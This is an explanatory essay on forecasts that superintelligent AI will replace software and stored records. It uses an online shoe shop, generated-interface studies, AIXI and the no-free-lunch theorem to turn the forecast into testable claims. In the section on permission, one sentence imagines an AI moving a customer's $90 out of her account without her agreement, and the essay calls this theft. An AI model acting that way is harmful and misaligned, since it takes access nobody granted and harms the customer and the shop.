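# Could a superintelligent AI do anything on demand? How to judge forecasts of unlimited capability

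## What is being forecast when an AI is said to do anything on demand

The on-demand forecast is that a sufficiently capable AI will produce any requested result directly, without purpose-built software or stored records. Today, a person who wants to edit a photograph or buy a train ticket uses a program written in advance, which relies on stored files and databases. If the forecast is right, both the programs and the stored data will disappear. The AI will make the picture, page or program when asked, and will infer from a few clues whatever the old system had to look up, including who is asking. The designer Ilya Birman reports in *Interfaces in the Age of AI* that people increasingly summarize this idea by saying that you can just ask AI for anything.

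Forecasters usually have a superintelligence in mind. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* gives the standard definition, from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as a mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that outplays every living person doesn't meet this definition, because it can only play chess.

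Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with people, which leaves open whether every request has an answer that a mind could find. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence would also draw against a careful child. Going from "far better than any human" to "anything on demand" requires a further claim, which is the one in dispute.

### The two halves of the forecast

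The forecast has two parts, and a person can accept either one and reject the other. Its supporters expect direct generation, which means producing a page, picture or program afresh for each request, to replace software written in advance. They also expect inference, which means working out something unobserved from what has been observed, to replace looking things up in records.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a small example of the appeal of direct generation. He had built a web app called MenuGen for diners who could not picture the dishes on a menu. The diner uploaded a photograph of the menu, and the app read the names of the dishes, used an image generator to draw each one, and laid out the results on a page. *Vibe coding MenuGen* recounts how he then added a login and payments to make it a product that strangers could use. He later came across a way to get pictures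 of the dishes by giving the same photograph to Google's Gemini model and asking it to draw them directly onto the menu. Karpathy (2026) concluded in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* that his app "shouldn't exist."

The example is fair, but the task is easy. The photograph contains every dish name the task requires, and Karpathy wanted only a generic idea of each dish, so a plausible picture was as useful as an accurate one. The task also didn't require keeping any information from one meal to the next.

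Technology executives have made the prediction for software in general. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of "software on demand" at the launch of the company's GPT-5 model, according to InnovationAus' *OpenAI launches GPT-5 as the AI industry seeks a return on investment*. Elon Musk expects phones without operating systems or apps, as Saleem reports in *Elon Musk's Vision Of The Future For Smartphones Resembles Plato's Cave*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a reason for his prediction, according to NewsX (2026). Companies build one program for millions of users to spread the expense of writing it. If writing software becomes "maybe essentially free", they no longer need to do this, and it starts to make sense to write a program for one person to use for one afternoon.

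Interface researchers have begun to build such systems. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*, hope for an "infinite catalog" of interfaces that a model makes on the spot, and Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues (2026), in *Solaris*, generate the screen frame by frame. *Neural Computers* (2026) describes prototypes for a single neural network that would do the work of both the operating system and the applications. Some designers would drop the screen altogether. Webster (2026), in *The Death Of The Button*, says that errands such as buying a pair of shoes now involve too many menus, forms and cookie pop-ups, and wants software that turns the wish into a purchase by itself.

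Money has moved in this direction, but mostly into more software. Olson (2026) reports in *AI is killing the app economy and building its successor* that only eight of the 195 start-ups in a recent spring batch at Y Combinator, a prominent programme for new companies, had a mobile app as their main product. Yet new releases on Apple's App Store rose by about 80% earlier in the year, because AI had made apps easy to write. At least one in six of the Y Combinator companies now builds tools that steer and check AI models while they work.

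The case for the other half of the forecast, about records, is older and more theoretical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people draw only a minute part of what they could from what they see, and that a superintelligence might think of general relativity after three video frames of a falling apple. He was writing about physics, but if his reasoning also applies to a shop's visitors, then the make of a phone, the hour of the visit and the rhythm of the typing might identify a visitor, and the shop could throw its customer list away. The forecast depends on extending his argument from the laws of nature, which are the same everywhere, to the details of one person's life.

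Objections come from several fields. The pseudonymous computational scientist titotal has written a long reply to the apple example. Physicists point out that small measurement errors can grow until a prediction is worthless, and computer scientists note that some answers take more steps to find than any machine could run. The economic objection is about cost, and Alaluf and colleagues partly concede it, acknowledging that generating every frame still costs more than serving a prebuilt page.

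Some people who make and sell software also have doubts, though they have a stake in the matter. Hale (2026) reports in *'They're not done'* that Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the database company Oracle, dismisses the fear that AI will kill off business software and expects it to help companies finish building their applications. Saxton (2026), in *The Anything App*, thinks that people will stop opening apps and will instead talk to a single AI that uses the apps for them. In this view, the apps remain in use out of sight and the data underneath become more valuable. *Calm Agent* (2026) warns that when a system regenerates an interface for a task that people dip into and leave again, they may have to wait for it and then hunt for controls that have moved.

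### What happens when a browser opens a page

One invented example can test most of this. A woman returns to an online shop where she bought boots last winter. She is still logged in from an earlier visit, and her basket still holds the $10 socks she added on Tuesday. She sees a pair of red shoes for $80, with three pairs left in her size. She adds the shoes to the basket and pays $90.

Her browser, the program that fetches and displays web pages, starts with only an address. It sends a request to the shop's server, a computer that responds by running code that programmers wrote in advance. The code reads from a database, which stores tables of products and prices, warehouse stock, customers, and the contents of their baskets. It puts the rows it needs into a page layout and sends the page back as text. The browser then fetches the pictures that the text refers to and displays the complete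 page on her screen.

The basic rules of the web treat every request as if it were the first, so an online shop that relied on them alone would lose track of a customer's basket between clicks. The information a system must remember from one moment to the next is called its state, and websites commonly use cookies to keep track of whose state is whose. A cookie is a small piece of data that the server attaches to a reply. The browser stores it and sends a copy with each later request to the same site. The cookie could contain the basket itself, but more often it contains only a reference number, and the shop stores the basket.

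Logging in uses the same technique. When the woman first typed her password, the code put it through a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, then checked that the result matched the one in the customer table. It did, so the code created a session token, a long random string that shows a request comes from someone already logged in. The code saved the token in the database beside her customer number and sent it to her browser in a cookie. The token has stood in for the password ever since. Anyone who copied it could shop as her, so many sites let tokens expire and ask for the password again before a risky step.

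Identifying someone means working out who they probably are, while authenticating them means requiring proof. A shopkeeper who greets a regular customer has identified her, but a bank clerk who asks for her passport is authenticating her. Karpathy describes a fault caused by confusing the two. The AI coding agent that wrote the payment part of MenuGen matched purchases to accounts by email address, so if a customer paid with one address and logged in with another, the payment had no account to go to. The fix was to store a permanent user number instead of guessing from the email address.

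Payment comes last. The shop's code sends the amount to a payment company, which gets approval from the woman's bank. The code then changes the database in one all-or-nothing step, called a transaction: it adds an order, subtracts one pair of shoes from the stock and empties the basket. If the power fails during this step, the database discards the half-finished changes. If two customers try to buy the last pair at the same instant, only one gets it.

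### The jobs that the software does

The visit took a few minutes, and in that time the software did six jobs.

| Job | In this visit | What does the job today |
|---|---|---|
| Showing | She sees the shoes, the price and the stock | Page layout, pictures, browser |
| Remembering | Tuesday's socks are still in the basket | Basket table in the database |
| Recognising | The shop connects her with last winter's boots | Cookie and customer table |
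| Proving identity | Nobody else can order on her account | Password and session token |
| Committing the shop to a price | The shop owes her the shoes for $80 | Price table and order confirmation |
| Recording a payment | $90 leaves her account once, and both sides can show it later | Payment company, bank, order table |

A good guess is worth much more in some of these jobs than in others. Thousands of different layouts would show the shoes well enough, so an AI has plenty of room to improvise when showing them. The socks and the boots are facts about the past, and an AI with enough clues might recover them. But the price is $80 because the shop chose it, and an AI that has studied every shoe shop in the world and guesses $78 has either misinformed the customer or cost the shop two dollars. Even Alaluf and colleagues, who want generated storefronts, write that in commercial settings "a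 convincing wrong answer is worse than no answer".

Payment is difficult because the woman, the shop and the bank must agree on what happened, perhaps months later or during a dispute over a refund. Some of the new start-ups that Olson describes exist for this reason. Salus stops AI agents from issuing refunds by accident, and Allowance gives an agent a temporary card number so that the buyer's real one stays hidden. Both are purpose-built software, written because AI agents have begun to handle money.

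### Counting information in bits

Whether an AI could recognise the woman without her cookie depends on how much information the remaining clues reveal, which can be measured in bits. One bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Suppose the shop has 1,048,576 customers, each equally likely to be visiting. A yes-or-no question that splits them evenly leaves 524,288, and a second leaves 262,144. Twenty such questions leave exactly one person, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, so 20 bits are enough to identify her. In general, picking one out of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits, or about 33 bits for everyone on Earth.

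Real clues seldom each provide a full bit of new information. If one customer in a hundred lives in a certain town, the answer to whether the visitor lives there will nearly always be no, so the question yields only about 0.08 bits on average. Clues also overlap. Someone who already knows the visitor's city learns nothing from being told the country. Twenty facts about a person can therefore add up to far less than 20 bits.

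Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic. In *That Alien Message* he grants that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that a bit unrelated to a quantity reveals nothing about it. He objects to people who hear that a limit exists and assume it must be low. Supporters and critics can thus agree on how to count information and still disagree about how much of it the traces of an ordinary visit contain.

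A session token commonly has 128 random bits, although 20 would be enough to identify one customer in a million. The extra bits are for authentication. With about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible tokens, nobody can realistically guess the customer's.

Even for this one visit, the forecast holds only if many things are true, and we can check them one by one. What outcome would show the forecast was wrong? Can an AI generate the shop's page for each visit and recognise the visitor without a cookie? How much can any mind infer from a few observations, and how far ahead can it predict? Which limits on computation have mathematicians proved, and which do they only assume? What does an AI need besides intelligence, and would a very capable AI still write and keep programs? How far can we extend the trend in AI's abilities so far?

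## Stating the forecast so that it could turn out false

Suppose that in 2040 the online shop still runs on a database. A critic would say the on-demand forecast had failed. A supporter could reply that the AI of 2040 is not yet capable enough, or that "anything" was never meant to cover this case. They could settle the argument only if they had agreed beforehand on what the AI was supposed to be able to do. "Can do anything" has several meanings, including one that leads to contradictions and one that is already true of a cheap laptop.

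### Omnipotence

Taken literally, the ability to do anything on demand is omnipotence, the unlimited power that theologians attribute to God. Philosophers test the idea with the paradox of the stone. Can an omnipotent being make a stone too heavy for it to lift? If it can, there is a stone it cannot lift, and if it can't, there is a stone it cannot make, so there is something it cannot do in either case.

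The usual reply goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held in the thirteenth century that omnipotence covers only what is logically possible. The words "square circle" describe nothing that God could fail to make. The philosopher George Mavrodes applied this to the stone paradox in 1963. If a being is omnipotent, "a stone too heavy for it to lift" is as contradictory as a square circle, so failing to make one is no weakness. Descartes thought that God's power was not bound by logic. Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1964 that such a being would escape the paradox too, since if it could make a stone it could not lift, it could also lift that stone. But nobody can reason about such a power, because any statement about it could be true along with its opposite.

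Supporters of the forecast can limit it to what is logically possible without giving up much. Nobody will blame an AI for failing to find a pair of shoes in a shop that is cheaper than every pair in the shop. But two requests can each be logically possible and still conflict. A shop could ask an AI for a session token that no machine can guess, including the AI itself, and a thief could ask the same AI to guess any shop's token. A machine might have either ability, but none could have both. "Any requested result" therefore can't mean every result that anyone could sensibly ask for.

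### Running any program

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine. It takes a description of any other computing machine, along with that machine's input, then works through the same steps and produces the same output. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is limited, which is why one laptop can both play chess and do the accounts.

AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this kind of generality in December 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence only seems general to us. People are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any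 finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they can learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)".

A forecast about web pages has to specify where the time, memory and data will come from. With unlimited time and memory, a twenty-year-old laptop could run any program that a superintelligence could run on an ordinary computer. The physicist David Deutsch explains in *Constructor Theory* (2012) that universal computers exist only because their definition ignores such limits. No computer design minimises time and memory for every task, so no computer could do every task if each had a limit on both.

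Even with a universal computer, someone still has to find the right program to run. There are about 10³⁰¹ different programs of 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, so nobody could find a good one by trying them all. Turing also proved that no program can solve certain well-defined problems. Even a perfect program for the shop would need the price of the shoes as input.

### The highest score across all environments

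A more demanding definition measures how well a machine performs. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), adding up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a game or a world that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

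K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the total. If one game takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 13, the second counts for an eighth as much. An agent that gets the full reward in the first game and nothing in the second therefore scores higher than an agent that gets half the reward in the first and all of it in the second.

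Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. People reject the formula because it is more complicated, even though it fits the four numbers equally well.

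The formula sensibly gives a low score to a specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it would learn a little in almost any setting.

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. At every step it considers all the environments that fit its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, works through every possible future, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because calculating K would require knowing which of the shorter programs will eventually stop and give an answer, and there is no general method for determining that. Even if K were supplied, working through every future would be hopeless in practice. The score can't be calculated exactly either. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness,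 2011), a computer can only approach the true value by calculating for longer and longer, so turning the formula into a practical test is not straightforward.

AIXI could not do everything either. Some environments in E give no reward whatever the agent does, so no agent can succeed in all of them. In others, good reasoning leads to disaster. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a stranger points to $10 notes one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" The player keeps each note only after saying yes. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be answering yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might survive. Intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, means making the choice most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, so an intelligent agent can still fail when it knows too little.

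### How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on which universal machine runs the program. Legg and Hutter call this the reference machine. Changing it alters the length, K, by at most a fixed number of bits. When the task is only to predict a sequence, the change adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions.

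*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent that also acts has no such protection. The proof uses a reference machine that gives very high weight to a world with a trap. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed rule, such as "do nothing", but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks the rule. As long as following the rule earns a little reward, AIXI keeps following it, because the risk of losing all future reward outweighs any likely gain. The agent never discovers its mistake, because while it follows the rule it sees the same things whether or not the trap exists.

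With suitable reference machines, AIXI can therefore get close to the lowest possible score, and a policy of doing nothing can get close to the highest. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, but its reference machine makes it stick to a rule that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Supporters of the formula can fairly reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter call their machines "unnatural", and Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference machine. Making the agent explore helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts for a while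 as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true. But Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that must sometimes take actions it calculates are probably very damaging or dangerous.

Some critics reject the preference for simplicity. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The formula is still useful for thinking about broad ability, but it can rank agents only after someone has decided which environments matter most. The top-ranked agent may still be unable to grant some requests.

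### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose every possible problem counts equally. A shop, for example, wants to predict which visitors will buy something. It has watched two visitors, who both bought, and a third arrives. Three visitors can buy or not buy in eight different patterns, all equally likely to begin with. Only two patterns fit what the shop has seen, and they differ only in what the third visitor does. The third visitor is therefore equally likely to buy or not, and no method of prediction can be right more than half the time.

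The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to all learning methods. Averaged equally over all possible problems, every method does equally well on cases it has not seen. Researchers normally try several methods on data they have held back and keep the one that does best. Wolpert, who proved the original versions of the theorem, points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that keeping the worst one would work equally well, averaged over all possible problems.

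Real problems are not an equal mixture of all possible ones. This is the best reply to critics of general AI who conclude that no machine can be good at everything, so each job will always need its own tool. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that almost all of the problems covered by the no free lunch theorem consist of patternless data. Fewer than one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real data usually compress well. The same kinds of pattern turn up in very different subjects. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, including records of advert clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks still learned to make useful predictions, although the tables looked nothing like photographs.

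Wolpert accepts that the real world need not be an equal mixture, but says this alone doesn't show which method to use. A method works well when its built-in assumptions fit the problems it is used on, and someone has to argue for or test that fit. The success of a few general designs across language, images and tables is good evidence of a fit over a wide range of human problems. The theorem is therefore a poor argument against the possibility of a very broadly capable AI.

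The theorem applies in full to a properly made session token, because every value is equally likely and there is no pattern to learn. The login system's designers created these conditions on purpose. Seeing a million other customers' tokens would not help an AI guess the next one, however intelligent it was.

### Anything that physics allows

Some supporters appeal to physics instead. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch calls a task possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and repeatedly something could perform it. Lack of knowledge or wealth is only a "parochial" obstacle. If no knowledge could ever remove an obstacle, he argues, that fact would itself be a law of nature, and the task would have been impossible all along. By this argument, people or machines with the right knowledge can do anything the laws of nature do not forbid. Deutsch told Horgan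 in an interview, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that nothing except the laws of physics can permanently prevent anyone from creating knowledge.

This is the best foundation for optimism about very capable AI, and it rightly requires anyone who calls a task impossible to name the law that forbids it. But it gives little indication of when the task will be done or what it will take. Deutsch addresses this in *The Principle of Optimism*, a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he writes that for any stated time and resources, either physics forbids solving a problem within them or there is a way to do it. A task that is possible by the end of the century may therefore be impossible within a week.

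One of Deutsch's examples is turning hydrogen into gold. If the gold is to weigh more than the hydrogen, the extra mass has to come from energy. Making two grams of gold from one gram of hydrogen would take at least 25 gigawatt-hours, about what a large nuclear reactor generates in a day. No real machine would get near that minimum, and even an AI with perfect knowledge of physics could not go below it.

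Deutsch's principle also cannot give a date. Solving a hard problem depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and he thinks nobody can foresee them. When President Kennedy announced the plan to land on the Moon, engineers needed alloys that did not yet exist. Deutsch thinks it was reasonable to expect the project to succeed, but that nobody could have predicted its success until it was well advanced.

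Deutsch's tasks also concern only what things are like, which leaves out facts such as which particular object something is. Turning a tower built like the Eiffel Tower into a billion toy models is a task in his sense, but turning *the* Eiffel Tower into them is not. In the shop's case, making a pair of red shoes is a task, but making it true that this shop owes this customer a pair for $80 is not, because that depends on what the two of them agreed.

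### Making the forecast true by definition

The forecast can never turn out false if any AI that falls short of it is said not to be a superintelligence. In an online discussion about AI risk, one participant wrote that a superintelligence with good values would create a utopia directly, and that a truthful one could at least explain how to build one with good values. Anything that could do neither, the participant wrote, was not a superintelligence. The participant later explained that a superintelligence is by definition something that acts optimally.

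This definition can be useful for asking what an ideal mind would do, but it can't support a prediction about machines that companies will build. If an AI shows the wrong price in 2040, a supporter of the forecast can say that it was not a superintelligence, and can say the same in 2050. No result could prove the forecast wrong, so nobody can use it to know what to expect. The definition also leaves open the main question, which is whether such a machine can exist. Another participant in the discussion similarly warned that people who assume optimal behaviour will probably misjudge what actual AIs can do.

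The psychologist Steven Pinker complained about this habit in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, a letter from the time of the language model GPT-3. He found most definitions of general AI either "circular" or "mystical", describing something like an all-knowing power to solve any problem. Nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs then, and he took this as a sign of its limits. People now use its successors for both, but his complaint about definitions doesn't depend on those examples. Critics can make the same mistake in reverse, by deciding that whatever a machine has just learned to do never required intelligence.

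Bostrom's definition avoids the problem because it compares an AI with people. Examiners could check whether a machine greatly outperforms experts in law, medicine, mathematics and other fields without considering web pages. They would then test whether it could run the shop without a database, and it could fail.

### What a claim about ability has to include

Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, points out that a scientific theory is informative about the world because it rules things out. The forecast "An AI can tell the woman what is in her basket" rules out almost nothing until someone adds five details.

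| Detail | What to specify | For the basket |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the AI gets to see | The basket table, or only her phone model and the hour of her visit |
| Computation | How much calculation it may do | A second's work for one processor, or a day's work for a data centre |
| Time | How soon it must answer | Before she gets tired of waiting |
| Physical means | What equipment it can use | A screen; to deliver the shoes, also a warehouse and a van |
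| Permission | What the people involved have allowed | Reading her history; to take payment, also charging her card |

The job is trivial with the basket table, but it may be impossible with only the phone model and the hour. Two people who disagree about whether "AI can do it" may be imagining different entries in the right-hand column.

More of one resource doesn't always make up for a shortage of another. Extra computers can save time when they can share the work, but not when each step has to wait for the one before. Extra data may not help if it is the wrong kind. Dominitz and Manski give the example of a US government survey in which over 40% of people do not answer questions about income. Asking ten times as many people would not reveal what the nonrespondents earn if the same share still didn't answer. Researchers need a different source, such as administrative records, or an assumption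 about the people who did not answer. An AI would need one of these too, and an answer based on an assumption could be only as reliable as that assumption.

Permission is different because it depends on other people's decisions. A clever enough AI might find a way to move $90 out of the woman's bank account without her agreement, but that would be theft, which neither she nor the shop requested.

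The claim should also include a success rate, since even ordinary software sometimes fails. A 99% success rate might be excellent for choosing a page layout but terrible for charging customers' cards.

### Three forecasts about web pages

We can now restate "AI will replace web pages" as three forecasts. In each, more of today's system disappears than in the one before. All three concern the hundred most visited online shops in the world on the date given. "Replace" should mean that web pages have been replaced at half or more of these shops, because a single demonstration wouldn't show that AI had replaced them in general use.

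| Forecast | Date | Test | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: at least 50 shops generate every product page afresh for each visit, using facts from stored records | End of 2030 | Inspectors open 1,000 pages at each shop and compare the prices and stock with its database | Fewer than 50 shops do this with at most one wrong page in 1,000 |
| Medium: at least 50 shops also have no programs of their own, and a general-purpose AI reads and changes the records directly | End of 2035 | Inspectors make 10,000 purchases at each shop, including races for the last pair | Fewer than 50 shops do this with no more errors than shops using ordinary programs |
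| Strong: at least 50 shops also store no cookies, customer lists, baskets or orders | End of 2040 | At each shop, 10,000 customers return on their own phones, and impostors try to pass as some of them | Fewer than 50 shops restore the right baskets and refuse the impostors as reliably as shops that keep records |

The dates are a matter of judgement, and a supporter who finds them too early can choose later ones, as long as they do so before the results are in. Karpathy's menu pictures are evidence only for the weak forecast.

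A forecast about what AI *will* do can fail even if the AI is able to do it. For example, shops might keep their old pages because the pages are cheaper or because a law requires shops to store receipts. To test what AI *can* do, researchers could build one trial shop, fill in the five details, and run the same inspections. To test a claim specifically about superintelligence, they would first need a machine that independent examiners had judged superintelligent. If no such machine existed by 2040, that claim would remain untested, but the strong forecast in the table would still have failed.

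The inspectors would also have to look for records and programs that the AI has made for itself. If the AI notes Tuesday's socks in its own memory, it has stored a basket, even if the shop no longer has a basket table. If it writes a checkout program in the morning and uses it all day, the shop has a program. A shop with only the stored notes could still count towards the medium forecast, but a shop with the checkout program could count only towards the weak one.

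## Can a web page be generated each time it is needed?

The weak forecast depends on an AI that can build a new product page for each visit and get the facts right. Engineers have tried two ways of doing this. In one, a language model (an AI that produces text) writes the page's code on request, and the customer's browser displays it. The other uses a world model, which predicts how an environment or a screen will change in response to what someone does. It draws the screen picture by picture, without page code. Both methods can produce screens that people like, but a shop also has to show the right price and keep track of what the customer has chosen.

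### Writing the page as code

The text of a web page includes HTML, which sets out the headings, pictures and buttons, and usually JavaScript, which makes the buttons respond. Language models have learned to write both.

Leviathan and colleagues at Google built such a system, called Generative UI, on the company's Gemini models. One of their test prompts was "orange shoes". The system adds standing instructions to a request like this, and these were about 3,000 words long in an early prototype. The model follows the instructions to work out what the person probably wants, search the web for facts, plan the page's features and write the whole page as a single document. Small programs written in advance then correct common faults, such as references to icons that don't exist, and the browser displays the result. The model writes an address containing a short description wherever a picture should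 go, and the browser sends this to a server that finds or generates a matching image. If the person asks for a change, the model writes the complete page again.

The prototype's instructions required the model to check factual claims by searching and not to make up data. The model also had to leave out any button with no working system behind it, so a page of red shoes could not have a "Buy" button unless someone had first connected the page to a shop. The instructions also banned storing data in the browser, so a shopping basket would vanish when the customer closed the page.

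To test the pages, the Google team took 100 random prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and excluded eight that seemed nonsensical or sensitive. They paid freelance web designers $100 to $130 a page to build sites for the same prompts. The designers typically spent three to five hours on each and could use AI tools. The comparison also included the top Google search result and two versions of a chatbot's answer, one in plain text and one with simple formatting such as headings and lists. Raters compared results in pairs, choosing one or neither, and two raters judged each result.

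| What raters saw | Elo score | Preferred the generated page | Preferred this instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-made site | 1800 | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| Generated page | 1736 | – | – |
| Formatted chatbot answer | 1438 | 82.8% | 13.9% |
| Top search result | 1352 | 90% | 6.7% |
| Plain-text chatbot answer | 1174 | 97.0% | 3.0% |

In Elo scoring, which comes from chess, a bigger lead means a higher expected share of wins. The experts' 64-point lead means they would be expected to win about 59% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. In direct comparisons, the generated page did at least as well as the expert's in half the cases. This gives supporters of the forecast strong evidence, since the expert had spent hours on one page and the model can make a page for any prompt.

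The raters saw pages prepared in advance, so the comparison did not include waiting time. Generating a page often takes a minute or two. A customer who looked at ten pairs of shoes could spend ten to twenty minutes waiting, or about half that if the browser showed each page while the model was still writing it. The scores also measured only which page people preferred, not whether its facts were right. When Google began offering the system in its Gemini app and in search in November 2025, Leviathan and colleagues acknowledged "occasional inaccuracies". The comparison also did not test whether people could buy something or return the next day and find their basket.

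Newer models made far fewer coding mistakes. On the LMArena prompts, the error rate was 60% with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 29% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and zero with the three later models, including Gemini 3. The improvement was smaller on the team's own list of 100 prompts, where even the weakest model made errors only 1% of the time. Leviathan and colleagues still list occasional code errors as a limitation. A page whose code runs without errors can also still show incorrect information, such as the wrong price.

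### Drawing the screen frame by frame

A world model produces the screen as a sequence of frames, like a film that responds to the viewer. Researchers at Meta and KAUST, a Saudi university, give the rule for doing this in *Neural Computers*:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t, u_t)

x_{t+1} ~ G(h_t)

Here x_t is the picture on the screen at step t, and u_t is the user's action, such as a click or key press. The model's internal state, h_t, is a large set of numbers that carries information from earlier steps. F and G are parts of a neural network trained on recordings of people or programs using computers. F combines the old state with the current picture and the user's action to make the new state. G uses the new state to assign probabilities to possible next pictures, and the ~ sign means that the system picks one at random according to those probabilities.

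Suppose the woman in the online shop clicks "Add to basket" beside the red shoes. The current picture, x_t, shows a basket containing one item, and u_t contains the position of her click. If the recordings included many shopping trips, G will probably generate a picture in which the number beside the basket changes from 1 to 2. The system has drawn the kind of picture that usually follows such a click, but no program has added the shoes to a list. Tuesday's socks will reappear later only if h_t still contains some information about them.

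*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an early system of this kind from the University of Waterloo and the National Research Council Canada, imitated a simple Linux desktop with four applications. The team trained its model on about 122,000 half-minute recordings, mostly of random clicks and keystrokes. The model generated 18 frames a second on a single high-end chip. When people saw real and generated clips of up to 20 seconds side by side, they were only slightly better than chance at picking the real one.

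The researchers added the video game Doom to the desktop without installing it. They spliced footage of it into recordings of the desktop, along with made-up clicks on a Doom icon, and the model learned to simulate opening, playing and closing it. This supports the idea that an interface can respond sensibly without an ordinary program behind it.

NeuralOS was much worse at keeping track of what had happened. In the test cases where the screen should have changed substantially, for example because an application opened, it produced the right kind of change 37.7% of the time. Always guessing the most common change would have been right 1.4% of the time. Some of NeuralOS's misses may have been the right change shown too early or too late. Rivard and colleagues also tested its memory by creating a folder, closing the window and reopening it up to 256 frames (about 17 seconds) later. The folder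 was still there in only 52% to 62% of the trials. This is impressive for machine learning, because the training examples of this task had a gap of only eight frames. But an online shop could not use a basket that lost its contents so often within seconds.

The Meta and KAUST team tried the method on text by training a video model on recordings of a terminal, a window in which people type commands and read the replies. On cleanly scripted recordings, the generated frames reached a character accuracy of 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and 31% of the lines matched exactly. That is too low for prices and order numbers, where every character has to be right. The team tested the model by replaying recorded inputs, so the results don't show how well it would work when a person reacts to its mistakes.

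The researchers also tested the model on arithmetic. On 100 problems it had not seen in training, it drew the correct answer 4% of the time. When they rewrote the prompts without changing the model, the score rose to 83%. A rewritten prompt could supply the answer, so the higher score does not necessarily show better reasoning. About half of the captions in the arithmetic training data had included the answer, so the model had practised copying answers onto the screen. The researchers conclude that the gain mainly shows how well the model follows its prompt.

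So such a model might neatly draw the shop's total of $90 once another program had added $80 for the shoes to $10 for the socks. But the limit may apply only to this model. OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 scored 71% on the same kind of test, although the researchers could not tell whether the video model had done the sums or a language model had worked out the answers first.

### Solaris and the generated clothes shop

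In Solaris, made by the AI video company Runway, a language model keeps track of the session and decides what each click or drag should mean, and a world model draws the result. Its developers, Alaluf and colleagues, started with a video generator that was far too slow to respond to a user. They changed it to produce one frame after another, cut the number of steps per frame, and trained it on its own output so that small flaws would build up more slowly.

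One demonstration of Solaris is a clothes shop. The customer supplies a selfie and drags a pair of red shoes onto it, and Solaris shows her wearing them and puts them in her cart. An ordinary shop could offer this only if programmers had already built a fitting-room feature. In another demonstration, the same drag across a picture of a hand can either zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand, depending on which action the language model assigns to it. This flexibility is the best argument for generating frames, since the designers don't have to foresee everything a user might want to try.

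Runway tested Solaris against pages coded by Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic. Both systems started from the same image and received the same request. 250 participants then compared recordings of the results, making nearly 7,500 judgments across 30 examples. They thought Solaris followed the request better in 62% of comparisons, and the coded page did in 25%. They found Solaris's behaviour more natural in 72%, and the coded page's in 21%. The remaining judgments were ties.

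Some of the published examples suited a video model. One request was for a smooth camera movement from a lighthouse balcony down to waves breaking on the rocks, which few web pages need. Participants also answered only those two questions. The study did not test whether a price stayed the same from one screen to the next or whether anyone could complete a purchase.

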